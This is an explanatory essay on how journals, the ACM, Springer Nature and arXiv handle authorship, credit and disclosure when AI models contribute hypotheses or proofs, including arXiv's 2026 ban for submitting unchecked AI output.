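# Credit and authorship in research when AI contributes ideas

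## What authorship does in research, and how AI came to supply ideas

An author of a research paper is someone named in the byline, the list of names under the title, as a maker of the work. Authors get credit for the result and are responsible for its errors. People who helped in smaller ways usually get an acknowledgement, a note of thanks that brings a little credit and no responsibility. Researchers developed these conventions for one another, and until recently nearly every helper they had to classify was human.

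In 2025 and 2026, AI models began to supply hypotheses, constructions, proof steps and eventually whole arguments. This happened first in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Journals, learned societies, AI companies and the websites that host preprints (papers that researchers post publicly before peer review) have since had to decide who should be named as an author, whom to thank and what to declare, and they have not all reached the same decisions.

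### Why a name on a paper matters

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the best-known account of scientific credit in the late 1950s. *The reward system of science* summarizes his view that the purpose of science is to extend certified knowledge, and that science has an elaborate system for rewarding people who serve that purpose and keep to its norms. One of those norms is that findings belong to everybody. A scientist who publishes a discovery gives it away and receives recognition in return, above all for priority, or finding the result first. Merton saw quarrels over priority as a normal product of the institution and not just a matter of vanity, because someone who finds the same thing a month later may have done equal work but gets very little for it.

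Recognition leads to jobs, grants and prizes. The committees that award them rarely have the time or expertise to work out who did what, so they rely on bylines. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025), a paper on measuring research through its publications, calls authorship "the most important operational proxy" for contribution, collaboration and responsibility. If bylines stop reflecting contributions, measures based on authorship lose their meaning.

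The modern definition of an author's responsibility emerged after a fraud at Harvard. In 1981, junior scientists who suspected the researcher John Darsee found fake data in a trash can. Dozens of retractions followed, and Darsee's co-authors denied responsibility for papers that carried their names. Arnold Relman, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*, objected that scientists cannot take the credit and none of the responsibility. According to a post on the PLOS blog *Absolutely Maybe*, the affair led medical editors to argue for years over what an author is. Publishers now rely on such definitions of an author's responsibility when they refuse to accept an AI system as an author.

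In *What's the Point of Authors?*, the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote compares publishing a paper to asserting something in conversation. A person who makes an assertion should believe it, know it to be true, avoid contradicting it elsewhere, and defend it or take it back when someone objects. On this view a byline both assigns credit and identifies who has these obligations to readers. Credit and the ability to defend a paper don't always go together. A technician may deserve credit for a measurement without being able to defend the theory, and a senior scientist may be able to defend a paper to which they contributed little. Habgood-Coote would replace the single status of author with four roles (contributor, spokesperson, writer and guarantor), and the essay's first page names about forty contributors and one person for the other three roles.

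Authorship credits people for their contributions and holds them responsible for the work. A language model separates these two functions more sharply than any technician does. It can produce a correct and original lemma, a smaller result on the way to a theorem, but nobody can deny it tenure or expect it to withdraw the paper five years later.

### Conventions that changed before

Most fields order names by contribution, and the first author has usually done the most work. Mathematicians traditionally list names alphabetically. The American Mathematical Society's statement *Joint Research and Its Publication* explains that asking which person contributed which ideas is often meaningless, because the ideas grow out of discussions among all the partners. Almost 60% of joint mathematics papers from 2009 to 2013 had alphabetical bylines. Across all fields, the practice is rare and shrinking.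 *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing* (Waltman, 2012) found that fewer than 4% of all publications in 2011 used alphabetical order intentionally, most commonly in mathematics, economics and high-energy physics.

An alphabetical byline thus does not show who had which idea or record that a machine had one. The American Mathematical Society's ethics rules do not help much. They require that everyone on the byline made a significant contribution, and that everyone who made one has the chance to sign. A model that supplies the decisive lemma plainly meets the first condition, but the second makes sense only for someone who can accept or decline.

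Experimental physicists moved much further from the lone author. In 1967 Alan Thorndike of Brookhaven National Laboratory described the experimenter as "not one person, but a composite". The mathematician Michael Harris retells this history in his essay *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026), drawing on the work of the historian Peter Galison. In 1988, years before their machine took any data, the physicists of the Stanford Linear Detector (SLD) adopted "Who Is an Author", under which every physicist would sign every physics paper and the engineers would also sign the first. The DØ collaboration, which ran a detector at the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago, went through several policies. Its rule of 2 June 1994 required authors to work twelve hours a week on a range of tasks for the experiment.

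Under rules like these, a signature shows that the signer belonged to the collaboration and worked for it, and no longer implies that they had the idea or even read the paper. Grim, in *Credit where credit is due*, describes the result at CDF, another Fermilab experiment. From April 2007, physicists knew almost all of its papers as the work of "T. Aaltonen et al.", because Timo Aaltonen, a graduate student who had not finished his PhD, came first in an alphabetical list of 602 people. Defenders of the system argued that the people who built the detector deserve as much credit as those who drew the final plot. But the system hurt younger physicists on the job market. In a 2006 survey at the BaBar experiment in California, 73% of the 48 graduate students who replied were unhappy with it. Duke University responded to the problem by asking tenure candidates, who might have 200 papers each, to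 pick the ten in which they had played a primary role. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors, and Habgood-Coote notes that a significant number of them had died by the time it appeared.

Harris concludes from this that authorship is a social convention that communities settle by political choice, not deduction. The physics cases support the claim that a community can redefine authorship when its way of working changes. They are weaker evidence about AI, because every member of SLD or DØ was a person whom colleagues could question about the work.

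Abuse of the byline is also old, and it takes two main forms. A ghost author writes the paper but is not listed, often to hide a commercial interest. By one estimate that Habgood-Coote cites, as many as a fifth of papers in medical journals have ghost authors. Gift authorship means listing someone who has not earned it. Garfield's *Giving Credit Only Where It Is Due* describes people who expect authorship in return for access to samples, facilities or patients, and little-known researchers who invite a famous colleague to sign. In a 2005 survey of scientists with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, 10% admitted to assigning authorship inappropriately. Concealing that a model found a paper's main argument resembles both abuses, because it hides a contributor and credits the people on the byline with an idea they did not have.

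Reformers answered such problems by describing contributions instead of only listing names. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, dates from 2015 and became a formal American standard in 2022. It has fourteen roles, from "Funding acquisition" to "Writing – original draft", and authors state who filled each one. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* that 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers from 2024 in one large database used it. Engineering, biomedicine, biology and chemistry use it most. Mathematics, where the question of ideas from AI first arose, is not among the leading fields.

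CRediT was designed for human contributors, as *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points out. Otherwise its first role, "Conceptualization", would seem the natural place to record that an idea came from a model, since the definition in NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022) begins with the word "Ideas". In the official examples of tasks for each role, AI appears as something that a person applies to data. Hosseini and colleagues, who include members of the committee that maintains CRediT, acknowledge that AI's role in research is growing, but say the 2015 version remains in use because the committee lacks the coordination and resources to revise it. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) contains a proposed extension, half-jokingly called CRediT-AIR, in which authors would report the extent and autonomy of AI involvement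 next to the human roles. The AI system would not become an author.

### Editing, searching and contributing ideas

Researchers use AI in three quite different ways, and a bare statement that "we used AI" covers them all.

When a model edits a paper, it corrects grammar, translates or tightens prose. The authors already know what they mean, so they can check the result by reading it, and the editing doesn't affect who gets credit for the science.

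Researchers can use a model to search for earlier work. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Igor Pak of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) praises ChatGPT for finding references and connections that Google Scholar misses because Scholar does not search by meaning. Credit belongs to the people whose papers the model finds, and the author must cite them as usual.

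A model contributes ideas when it supplies a hypothesis, a construction, a proof step or an entire argument. Byline credit exists to recognize this kind of work. A one-line disclosure modelled on editing ("we used a language model to improve the text") leaves out nearly everything a reader would want to know about such a contribution. The information theorists Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, object that even "the AI proved the theorem" obscures the differences that matter. For each result, they ask whether a human posed the problem, or the AI sharpened or originated it. They also ask whether the solution came from a short prompt, a long exchange, or an automated system that generated and tested many attempts. Finally, they ask who checked the reasoning, which could be nobody, the authors, an independent expert, or a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming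 language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

Their answers show where habits formed around editing go wrong. Editing encourages people to measure AI's contribution by the amount of text it wrote, so that a short passage seems to matter little. But in mathematics a lemma of a few lines may remove the main obstacle to a theorem, and Tian and Narayanan want authors to disclose such a lemma prominently whatever its length. Authors who carefully check and approve an edited sentence make it their own. If they verify a key lemma that a model found, they establish that it is correct, but the idea still came from the model.

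Tian and Narayanan reject percentage splits between human and machine because time spent, number of proof steps and originality would each give a different figure. They also don't allocate intellectual credit, so even a careful disclosure under their plan would show readers how a result came about without settling who deserves recognition for it. They suspect that credit for making discoveries may come to count for less, while credit for posing problems, checking results and explaining them may count for more.

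Sometimes nobody can say whose idea it was. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, and his colleagues used systems built on Google's Gemini model to work on a problem in algebraic geometry. They first gave the AI a simple case. Its proof revealed a structure they had not seen, and from that they worked out how a much more general argument should go. They sketched the argument and had the model fill in the details. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked *Quanta*. He believed he would have found the proof himself given enough time, then said he was not sure. Mathematicians' old reason for listing authors alphabetically, that ideas grow out of conversation, applies here almost unchanged, except that the AI cannot be listed as an author.

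### From summer 2025 to autumn 2026

AI systems could already edit and search by July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Although those problems had known answers, the results persuaded researchers to try the models on open questions. Johannes Schmitt of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich says the models went from being a useful search engine to a good conversation partner that year.

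In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question, whether one of Yurii Nesterov's optimization methods always converges. The model kept producing wrong proofs with useful steps, and Ryu fed the correct parts back to it. A simplified version of the question took about 12 hours of work over three days. In November a team including Terence Tao published the results of trying AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It improved on the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36.

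Two preprints followed in January 2026, one of them Vakil's. The other reported that a program from AlphaEvolve had led five mathematicians to large hypercubes they had not asked it to look for, inside a well-studied structure on permutations. In February, entrants in the First Proof challenge had a week to run their models on ten research-level questions, and the models solved more than half.

The results then extended to famous problems. In May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University found a proof of a singularity, a point where a solution breaks down, in the three-dimensional Euler equations for fluids without friction. A few days later, on 23 August, Alpöge announced a complex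 structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which mathematicians had sought since 1947, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Anthropic's model Claude. In September, as Konstantin Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, *Quanta*'s dispatch on mathematics and AI, OpenAI's mathematicians announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction. That resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a dispute over credit began immediately.

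In October, Tian and Narayanan wrote about recent work in information theory. They judged that AI was most directly changing how problems are solved, and that its future role in choosing problems was still unclear.

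## Journals: AI cannot be an author, and its use must be declared

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that winter several researchers listed it as an author on their papers. Journals had no policy for this and, as *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* recounts, scrambled to write one. The first proposals differed widely. The philosophers Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it contributed substantially. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote in a January 2023 editorial that ChatGPT could not be an author and that papers could not contain any text it had generated. Breaking this policy would be misconduct, no different from plagiarism or altered images.

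The common rule came from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers. In its position statement of 13 February 2023, COPE (2023) joined the *JAMA* journals and the World Association of Medical Editors in saying that AI tools cannot be authors. It reasoned that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work and, because it has no legal standing, cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences. Authors may use AI, but they have to say in the methods section which tool they used and how, and they are responsible for the whole paper, including the parts AI produced.

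The American Mathematical Society's publications committee adopted this statement, according to AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks to authors, read 49 publishers' and journals' policies in October 2026. Its *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) reports that 45 of them rule out AI authors and the other four don't address the question. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reported that the *Science* family had dropped Thorp's ban on AI text and would accept such text if authors disclosed it.

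### Who may sign and what they must declare

The most widely used definition of an author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations thousands of medical journals follow. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
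- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- final approval of the version to be published
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved

A language model can help conceive a study and write a draft. It does not meet the last two authorship criteria, approving the text and agreeing to be accountable for it, because both are commitments, which a model cannot make.

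The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of computer science's main journals and conference proceedings, states more bluntly, as its first criterion, that an author must be "an identifiable human being". It doesn't permit collective authorship, so a company cannot be listed as the author in place of its staff. OpenAI's recent papers would break this rule. Authors must also take full responsibility for all of the content. ACM (2023) asked them for "substantial intellectual contributions". The current text, which Michael Harris reproduces in his Silicon Reckoner newsletter post *Quick clarification on authorship*, asks for contributions that are "substantial and demonstrable".

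Publishers agree much less about what authors must declare. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the ACM's computer science education conference, SIGCSE TS, gives the ACM's current rule. *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* gives the rules of Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy* summarizes the rules of the *Science* journals.

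| Rule | Declare in the methods section | Declare elsewhere | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPE | AI used for writing, images, or collecting and analysing data | | None named |
| ICMJE | AI used for data collection, analysis or figures | Writing help in the acknowledgments; all uses in the cover letter | None named |
| ACM, quoted by SIGCSE TS | Any use in the research that bears directly on the conclusions | | Help with writing |
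| Springer Nature, *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* | Generative AI used in the research | An "AI Use Declaration" at the end, which also covers preparing the manuscript | None named |
| *Science*, summarized by Manusights | Data generation or analysis; code changes that alter what a program does | Drafting, translation and editing of data graphics in the acknowledgments; a note in the cover letter | Polishing language, searching the literature, gathering references, formatting |

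Two of these publishers have recently changed their disclosure rules in opposite directions. Springer Nature used to tell authors, on a page titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that they did not need to declare AI-assisted copy editing, but it now says that they should. In 2023 the ACM required full disclosure of all generated content, with exceptions for spelling checkers and translation. By June 2026 it had dropped the requirement for writing but kept it for research.

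The ACM's line better reflects the difference between editing and contributing ideas, since readers gain little from being told that a model tidied a paragraph. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) makes this point and also argues that researchers should not have to declare AI as such, even in experiments, because it is built into code editors, spreadsheets and search engines and they may not know when they are using it. The post's author, a general co-chair of a 2027 ACM conference on recommender systems, says that an AI wrote most of it.

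Under the written rules, an author who hides AI use can face serious consequences. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. It belongs to a new section, part of the revision that ICMJE (2026) announced in January. COPE's revised retraction guidelines list undisclosed AI involvement among the kinds of misrepresentation that justify retracting a paper, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The rules are weaker on detection. The *Science* policies describe software for finding plagiarism and manipulated images but no dedicated step for finding AI text, so the journals depend on authors to be honest.

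### The responsibility argument

COPE states in one sentence that AI tools cannot take responsibility. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) give the reasoning in three steps in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. They apply it to AI research agents, systems that can plan a study, run it and write it up with little supervision.

An author must be morally responsible for the work. If nobody can reproduce the data, or an image looks fabricated, someone has to explain and, if necessary, take the blame. An author also has to consent to publication, and only someone who can make informed choices can do that.

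Second, an AI agent cannot be morally responsible. Resnik and his co-authors say that a person is morally responsible for an act if they caused it, are a moral agent, and had a duty that applied to it. In their example, a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop isn't to blame, because the child cannot yet act on moral principles. The parent is to blame for failing to supervise. On their view, a moral agent understands its duties and is motivated from within to fulfil them. They see too little evidence that current AI systems can do either, since these systems seem to lack a body, consciousness, a personal history, and emotions such as guilt.

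Third, it follows that an AI agent cannot be an author, however much of the work it did.

The second step is the most open to dispute, and Resnik and his co-authors acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower bar for moral agency. But the conclusion doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. A reader commenting on Harris's post offers a simpler premise, that accountability only means something if it can make a difference to whoever is held accountable. A retraction damages a researcher's reputation and perhaps ends their job, but it makes no difference to present language models.

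In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Levy (2024) agrees that AI systems cannot answer for papers but says that authorship in the sciences has never required this of people. Particle physics papers with hundreds or thousands of authors support him, since no single author could defend a whole paper. Levy sees three options. Journals could drop responsibility as a criterion. They could keep it and exclude AI, but would then have to substantially revise current practice. Or they could require each author to be responsible only for their own intellectual contribution.

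This objection works well against the ACM's rule, which requires every author to take full responsibility for all the content. It is weaker against ICMJE's, which only requires an author to make sure that questions get investigated and resolved. A clinician who can't follow the statistics in a joint paper can still promise that, but a model can't. The ACM also makes an exception for authors who met the criteria but died before publication, who may stay on the byline with their family's permission. They can't answer questions either, though they did accept the responsibility while they were alive.

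Resnik and his co-authors reply to Levy that flawed research can harm patients and the public, so someone must answer for it. They compare AI agents to a car's fuel pump. A mechanic may say that the pump was "responsible" for a breakdown, but people fix or replace a pump rather than praise or blame it. They therefore argue that researchers should name the AI tools they used, so that others can judge how far to trust the results, and should remain answerable themselves. If an agent fabricates data, they would hold the human who used it responsible for the misconduct. They admit that this is harsh, since a lab head doesn't usually take full responsibility for a student's fraud, but argue that otherwise nobody would be responsible.

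They also briefly address predictions about AI. AI systems may one day become moral agents, but an eight-year-old who will be an adult in ten years still can't vote now. AI systems may gain legal status, as corporations did, but American patent law still doesn't recognize corporations as inventors after more than 130 years of corporate rights. Legal recognition also wouldn't necessarily make AI authorship ethical.

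### Cases that test the argument

In *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes some thought experiments. In the first, you write a paper with a student by email. Each of you contributes half, so you plan to be coauthors. Then you discover that the student was mostly pasting your emails into ChatGPT and sending back its answers. Fortnow thinks the student should not be listed as an author, but finds it strange that you would then be the only one.

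The journals' rules lead to the same result. The student made no substantial intellectual contribution and ChatGPT cannot take responsibility, so you are the sole author and have to declare the use of AI. This feels strange because the responsibility argument only rules out who can be an author. Half of the ideas did not come from you, and no person has earned credit for them. The result also depends on how little the student did. Ernest Ryu, who steered ChatGPT past its wrong proofs, clearly contributed to the one that worked. Many ways of working with a model fall between these two cases, and none of the policies specifies how much selecting and steering makes someone an author.

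Fortnow's second case is an AI mathematician that needs no prompts to read papers and occasionally write one. He says the author is whoever built the AI. He then asks who the author is when someone simply tells an ordinary AI agent to read papers, prove theorems and write up the results, but he leaves that question open.

ICMJE's criteria would exclude both people, at least until they did more. Building a machine is not the same as conceiving the particular study it later produces, and typing a general instruction is even less so. Resnik and his co-authors call this the "no eligible authors" problem. They would solve it by requiring people to contribute more, preferably from the start. If a study is already finished, someone could audit the analysis, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation of the data. Resnik's group accepts that adding human work afterwards is "less than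 ideal". It may well improve the paper, but it also lets people earn authorship of a discovery they had no part in, which is close to the gift authorship that the rules forbid.

Another commenter under Harris's post proposes listing the AI as an author and having the humans answer for its work. The ACM already holds every author responsible for the whole paper, so if the humans already answer for the AI's part, why not name it? Resnik and his co-authors consider a similar proposal, but only as a way around the difficulty of telling human text from AI text. They reply that authorship rules have always been hard for journals to enforce, yet ghost and honorary authorship are still wrong. This is a fair answer about detection, but it doesn't explain why a human guarantor wouldn't be enough.

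Their example of the broken plate helps the other side, because it shows that one person can answer for what another has done. The parent pays for the plate, but the child broke it, and if the child paints a picture, the parent doesn't become the painter. The better objection is that readers use a byline to find out who takes responsibility for a paper. If some of the names belonged to systems that take none, journals would have to mark which authors do, as Habgood-Coote's separate roles of contributor and guarantor would. Under the single status of author that journals now use, declaring the use of AI gives readers the same information without the confusion.

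At least one event, the Agents4Science conference in October 2025, did the opposite and required each paper to have an AI system as its first author. The conference shows that an AI can be listed as an author, since organizers can define authorship however they like for their own proceedings. But it is a poor test of the responsibility argument, which concerns what happens when a published result turns out to be wrong and somebody has to correct it.

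### When the model supplied the idea

Most of these policies were written when the main worry was AI-generated prose, and the uses they list reflect that. ICMJE's definition of an author begins with conception, but its examples of AI use to declare are writing, data collection, analysis and figures. The *Science* guidelines, as Manusights summarizes them, cover code, data, text, translation and graphics. The ACM lists a dozen activities, from designing experiments to archiving code, but doesn't mention conjectures or proofs.

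General clauses fill some of the gap. The ACM's list ends with any other aspect of the research that is directly relevant to the conclusions, which must include a proof of the main theorem. *Science* asks authors to note any AI they used as a component of their research. A careful author would read these clauses as covering ideas, although a reluctant one could find nothing to declare in the lists. A model's proof of a simple case showed Ravi Vakil and his colleagues how a general argument might go. That proof may have been the model's most important contribution, but it fits none of the lists.

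Springer Nature comes closest to addressing the question directly. Its framework, dated August 2026 in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), sorts uses of AI by risk. Green uses, such as polishing language, add no new intellectual content. Amber uses, such as having a model suggest an experimental approach, may add some, and they require human checking and disclosure. Red uses, which are forbidden, include generating hypotheses, analyses or conclusions "and presenting them as human-derived", and using a language model for core research reasoning without disclosure.

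So a researcher who passes off a model's hypothesis as their own breaks the rules, and that is the clearest statement about ideas in any of these policies. The rules are less clear for a researcher who is open about it. Suppose a model proves a theorem, a mathematician checks every line, and the paper says so. The disclosure and checking suggest that this use is amber. But the framework also says that AI "must not determine conclusions" and puts any use that replaces accountable human contribution in red. A model that proves a theorem has arguably done both, so an editor could cite the framework to either accept or reject the paper.

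ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* used to require that a paper represent the authors' own novel intellectual contributions and be "not primarily the result of the tool's generative capabilities". A paper whose main argument came from a model would have failed that test even with full disclosure. The revised passages that SIGCSE TS quotes contain no such limit, although authors must still show a substantial contribution of their own. It is unclear from the policy whether checking a model's proof is enough.

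ICMJE also makes authors responsible for citing the right sources for anything a model produces, and it doesn't accept AI-generated material as a primary source. If a model supplies a lemma that the authors cannot find in the literature, they have no earlier paper to cite, and they can't cite the model as its author. They can record where the lemma came from only in the declaration.

Springer Nature asks researchers to declare tool versions, dates of use, prompts and the extent of the AI's contribution. *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* proposes replacing short statements with a provenance log of the prompts, the ideas a system generated, the experiments that failed and the results that the researchers discarded. Such a log could show that a key step first appeared in a model's output. It would work best for automated systems that record what they do, and less well for a mathematician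 who talks to a chatbot for a month and has the decisive thought away from the computer.

Resnik and his co-authors give fair assignment of credit as the first reason to disclose AI use, and they suggest disclosing it in the methods section. But a hiring committee that goes by the byline will still credit the humans with the idea, however accurately the methods section describes the model's contribution.

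## arXiv: penalties for unchecked AI output

In physics, mathematics and computer science, authors often post a paper on arXiv first, where readers can see it months before a journal applies any rules to it. arXiv is a free preprint server that opened in 1991, holds more than three million articles and became an independent nonprofit in July 2026. It does not run peer review. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in their subjects check that a submission is in the right category, meets basic scholarly standards and would interest researchers in the field. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Shanghai news outlet known in English as The Paper, reports that nearly 300 moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day.

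arXiv's moderators can affect who gets priority for a result, though they don't check proofs. Researchers often decide who was first by when each paper appeared on arXiv. According to the help page *Availability of submissions*, a paper gets its identifier only when arXiv announces it, moderation may delay this, and arXiv cannot back-date the identifier. A rival's paper may come out during the delay. This is more likely when several groups can give the same open problem to the same model in the same week. An author whom arXiv bans loses the usual way of putting a dated claim before the whole field.

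### Rules before the ban

arXiv adopted its policy on generative AI on 31 January 2023, two weeks before COPE's statement. The announcement, which UKSG (2023) reproduced, ruled out ChatGPT as an author for the reason COPE would give, and also because a program cannot agree to arXiv's terms and conditions. Under the policy, authors must report any significant use of sophisticated tools, including AI that generates text. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced it.

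Only the duty to report AI use applies to ideas that come from a model, and it is loosely worded. It requires authors to follow their subject's standards for describing methods. Experimental physicists are used to naming software in a methods section, but most mathematics papers have no such section, so in 2023 mathematicians had hardly any standard to follow.

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The section was receiving hundreds of reviews every month, and language models had made them easy to write. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an existing rule.

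On 21 January 2026, arXiv tightened its rules for first-time submitters. An email address from a reputable institution had been enough, but newcomers now also need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field (Library Learning Space, 2026). In mathematics, people with an institutional address may get the endorsement automatically if they have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to curb fraudulent submissions.

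Both changes use a referee's or colleague's approval as a rough guide to quality, regardless of how an author used AI. This takes moderators little work, but it doesn't show where a paper's ideas came from.

### How the one-year ban works

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced in a thread on X that arXiv would impose a one-year ban for a single offence of submitting unchecked AI output. The librarian Tay, of Singapore Management University, noted that the announcement was not on a formal arXiv page. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already been punishing breaches of its code of conduct, but without standard penalties.

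arXiv penalizes submitting a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a language model's output. Dietterich's examples, quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, include a hallucinated reference, which cites a work that does not exist; a chatbot's comment to its user, such as an offer to revise its summary; and an instruction to replace a table's made-up data with real measurements.

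Cases start when arXiv's software flags a suspect submission or when a reader files a Code of Conduct complaint about a public paper, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). The type of complaint seems to matter. When one researcher replied to Dietterich's thread that an earlier report of a paper with invented references had produced no result, Dietterich asked whether it had been a Code of Conduct complaint.

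A moderator then has to verify and document the evidence, and the section chair has to confirm it, according to The Next Web. Authors can appeal before the ban becomes final, TechSpot (2026) reported. These steps matter because the penalty is heavy and the software can be wrong. They work best for evidence that anyone can check, such as whether a cited article exists.

After the one-year ban, the author may submit only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. Ars Technica (2026) took this condition to be permanent, but Sigurðsson said in July that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement. He said arXiv imposes the condition in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers. Mathematics journals can take a year or more to referee a paper, so the condition may still last longer than the ban.

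arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible together, with two exceptions. The first covers people who never agreed to be on the paper. Sigurðsson says that adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions involved. The second covers collaborations with thousands of members. arXiv would not suspend them all, but would leave the collaboration to find and punish the person who posted the paper without clearance. That person might still face a suspension from arXiv as well. Sigurðsson says there have been several cases of members bypassing their collaboration's internal checks, and of outsiders naming a collaboration that knew nothing about the paper.

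### One paper caught, another missed

Suppose two mathematicians spend a year proving a theorem without AI, then ask a chatbot to tidy the bibliography. It adds an article that doesn't exist, and neither of them notices. A reader can't find the article and complains. After a moderator documents the problem and the section chair confirms it, arXiv bans both authors for a year, even though the theorem may well be correct and every idea in it is their own.

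Suppose two mathematicians give a model an open problem, and it returns the construction their whole proof depends on. They check every line, write the paper themselves, cite only real articles and never mention the model. They have broken the 2023 policy, which required them to report significant use of AI. But the ban applies to authors who failed to check a model's output, so it doesn't cover them. The only evidence is in their chat history, which moderators don't see.

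So the ban penalizes authors for carelessness but not for concealing their use of AI, and it gives them no reason to disclose it. If the first pair had declared their use of the chatbot, the invented article would still have been in their bibliography. The second pair risk no penalty under this rule if they keep quiet. Stray chatbot comments are also among the few visible signs that a model contributed to a paper, and authors who learn to delete them remove that evidence along with the mistake.

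arXiv has reasons for drawing the line here. Moderators can look up a reference, but they cannot find out who first thought of a lemma, and a ban for concealment would often rest on suspicion. Dietterich's justification is also about reliability rather than credit: if authors did not check the model's output, readers can't trust anything in the paper. This is convincing for a results table full of placeholder numbers, since the findings depend on it. It is less convincing for the first pair's paper. An invented reference shows that nobody checked the bibliography, but a reader can still check the proof line by line.

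### Objections and arXiv's replies

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban. Richardson said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that thousands of papers with hallucinated references are likely to reach arXiv every year, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. The estimate comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin et al., 2026), a study of four repositories, including arXiv, that estimated there were at least 146,932 invented citations in 2025. If arXiv pursues only a few cases to save work, Richardson argued, the risk of punishment will be too low to deter anyone.

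Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who studies paper mills (businesses that sell papers and places on bylines), welcomed the ban in the same article. Abalkina said that research has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them, and that the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills. arXiv does not claim to detect every violation. Sigurðsson says that detection tools exist but take a lot of work to test and deploy, and that they soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt.

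There appears to be no public count of the authors arXiv has banned, though one would help to settle this argument. 澎湃新闻, summarizing a report in *Nature*, says that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references, but it gives no number and may be referring only to the announcement of the rule.

Enforcement may also be uneven. Yin's study found that invented references are especially common in papers by small and early-career teams, so even a consistent rule would affect them most. Human confirmation protects authors against false accusations, but it does not ensure that arXiv examines everyone's papers equally closely. Sigurðsson says the number of submissions held back for review has risen even faster than the rejection rate. A sound paper that the software wrongly flags will pass review, but the check may delay it by days or weeks in a race for priority.

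Joint liability is hard on co-authors who divide their work. A statistician who analysed the data may never have looked at the literature review where a colleague pasted a fake citation. arXiv's answer is its 2023 policy, which matches the ACM's rule on responsibility, so Levy's objection applies to both. For very large collaborations, arXiv already looks for the individual at fault. It doesn't do this for a team of five, though the members could probably identify that person more easily.

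Other critics consider the penalty too harsh. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, agrees that people should think less of authors who include fake references, but regards the offence as closer to speeding. "Mistakes happen," he said in Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* Many academics disagreed, and some called him a fraud on X. Miller's argument is reasonable for a single bad citation in an otherwise careful paper, and arXiv could reserve the full-year penalty for placeholder data or repeated fabrication. But checking one's own references takes little time, and a warning would do little to deter authors who submit papers in bulk.

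*Nature* also reported the objection that banned researchers will carry on elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to host irresponsible work, and that platforms should cooperate to remove it. A ban would hurt a mathematician whose colleagues all read arXiv much more than a paper mill, which may lose little by moving to another server.

### The October 2026 cap

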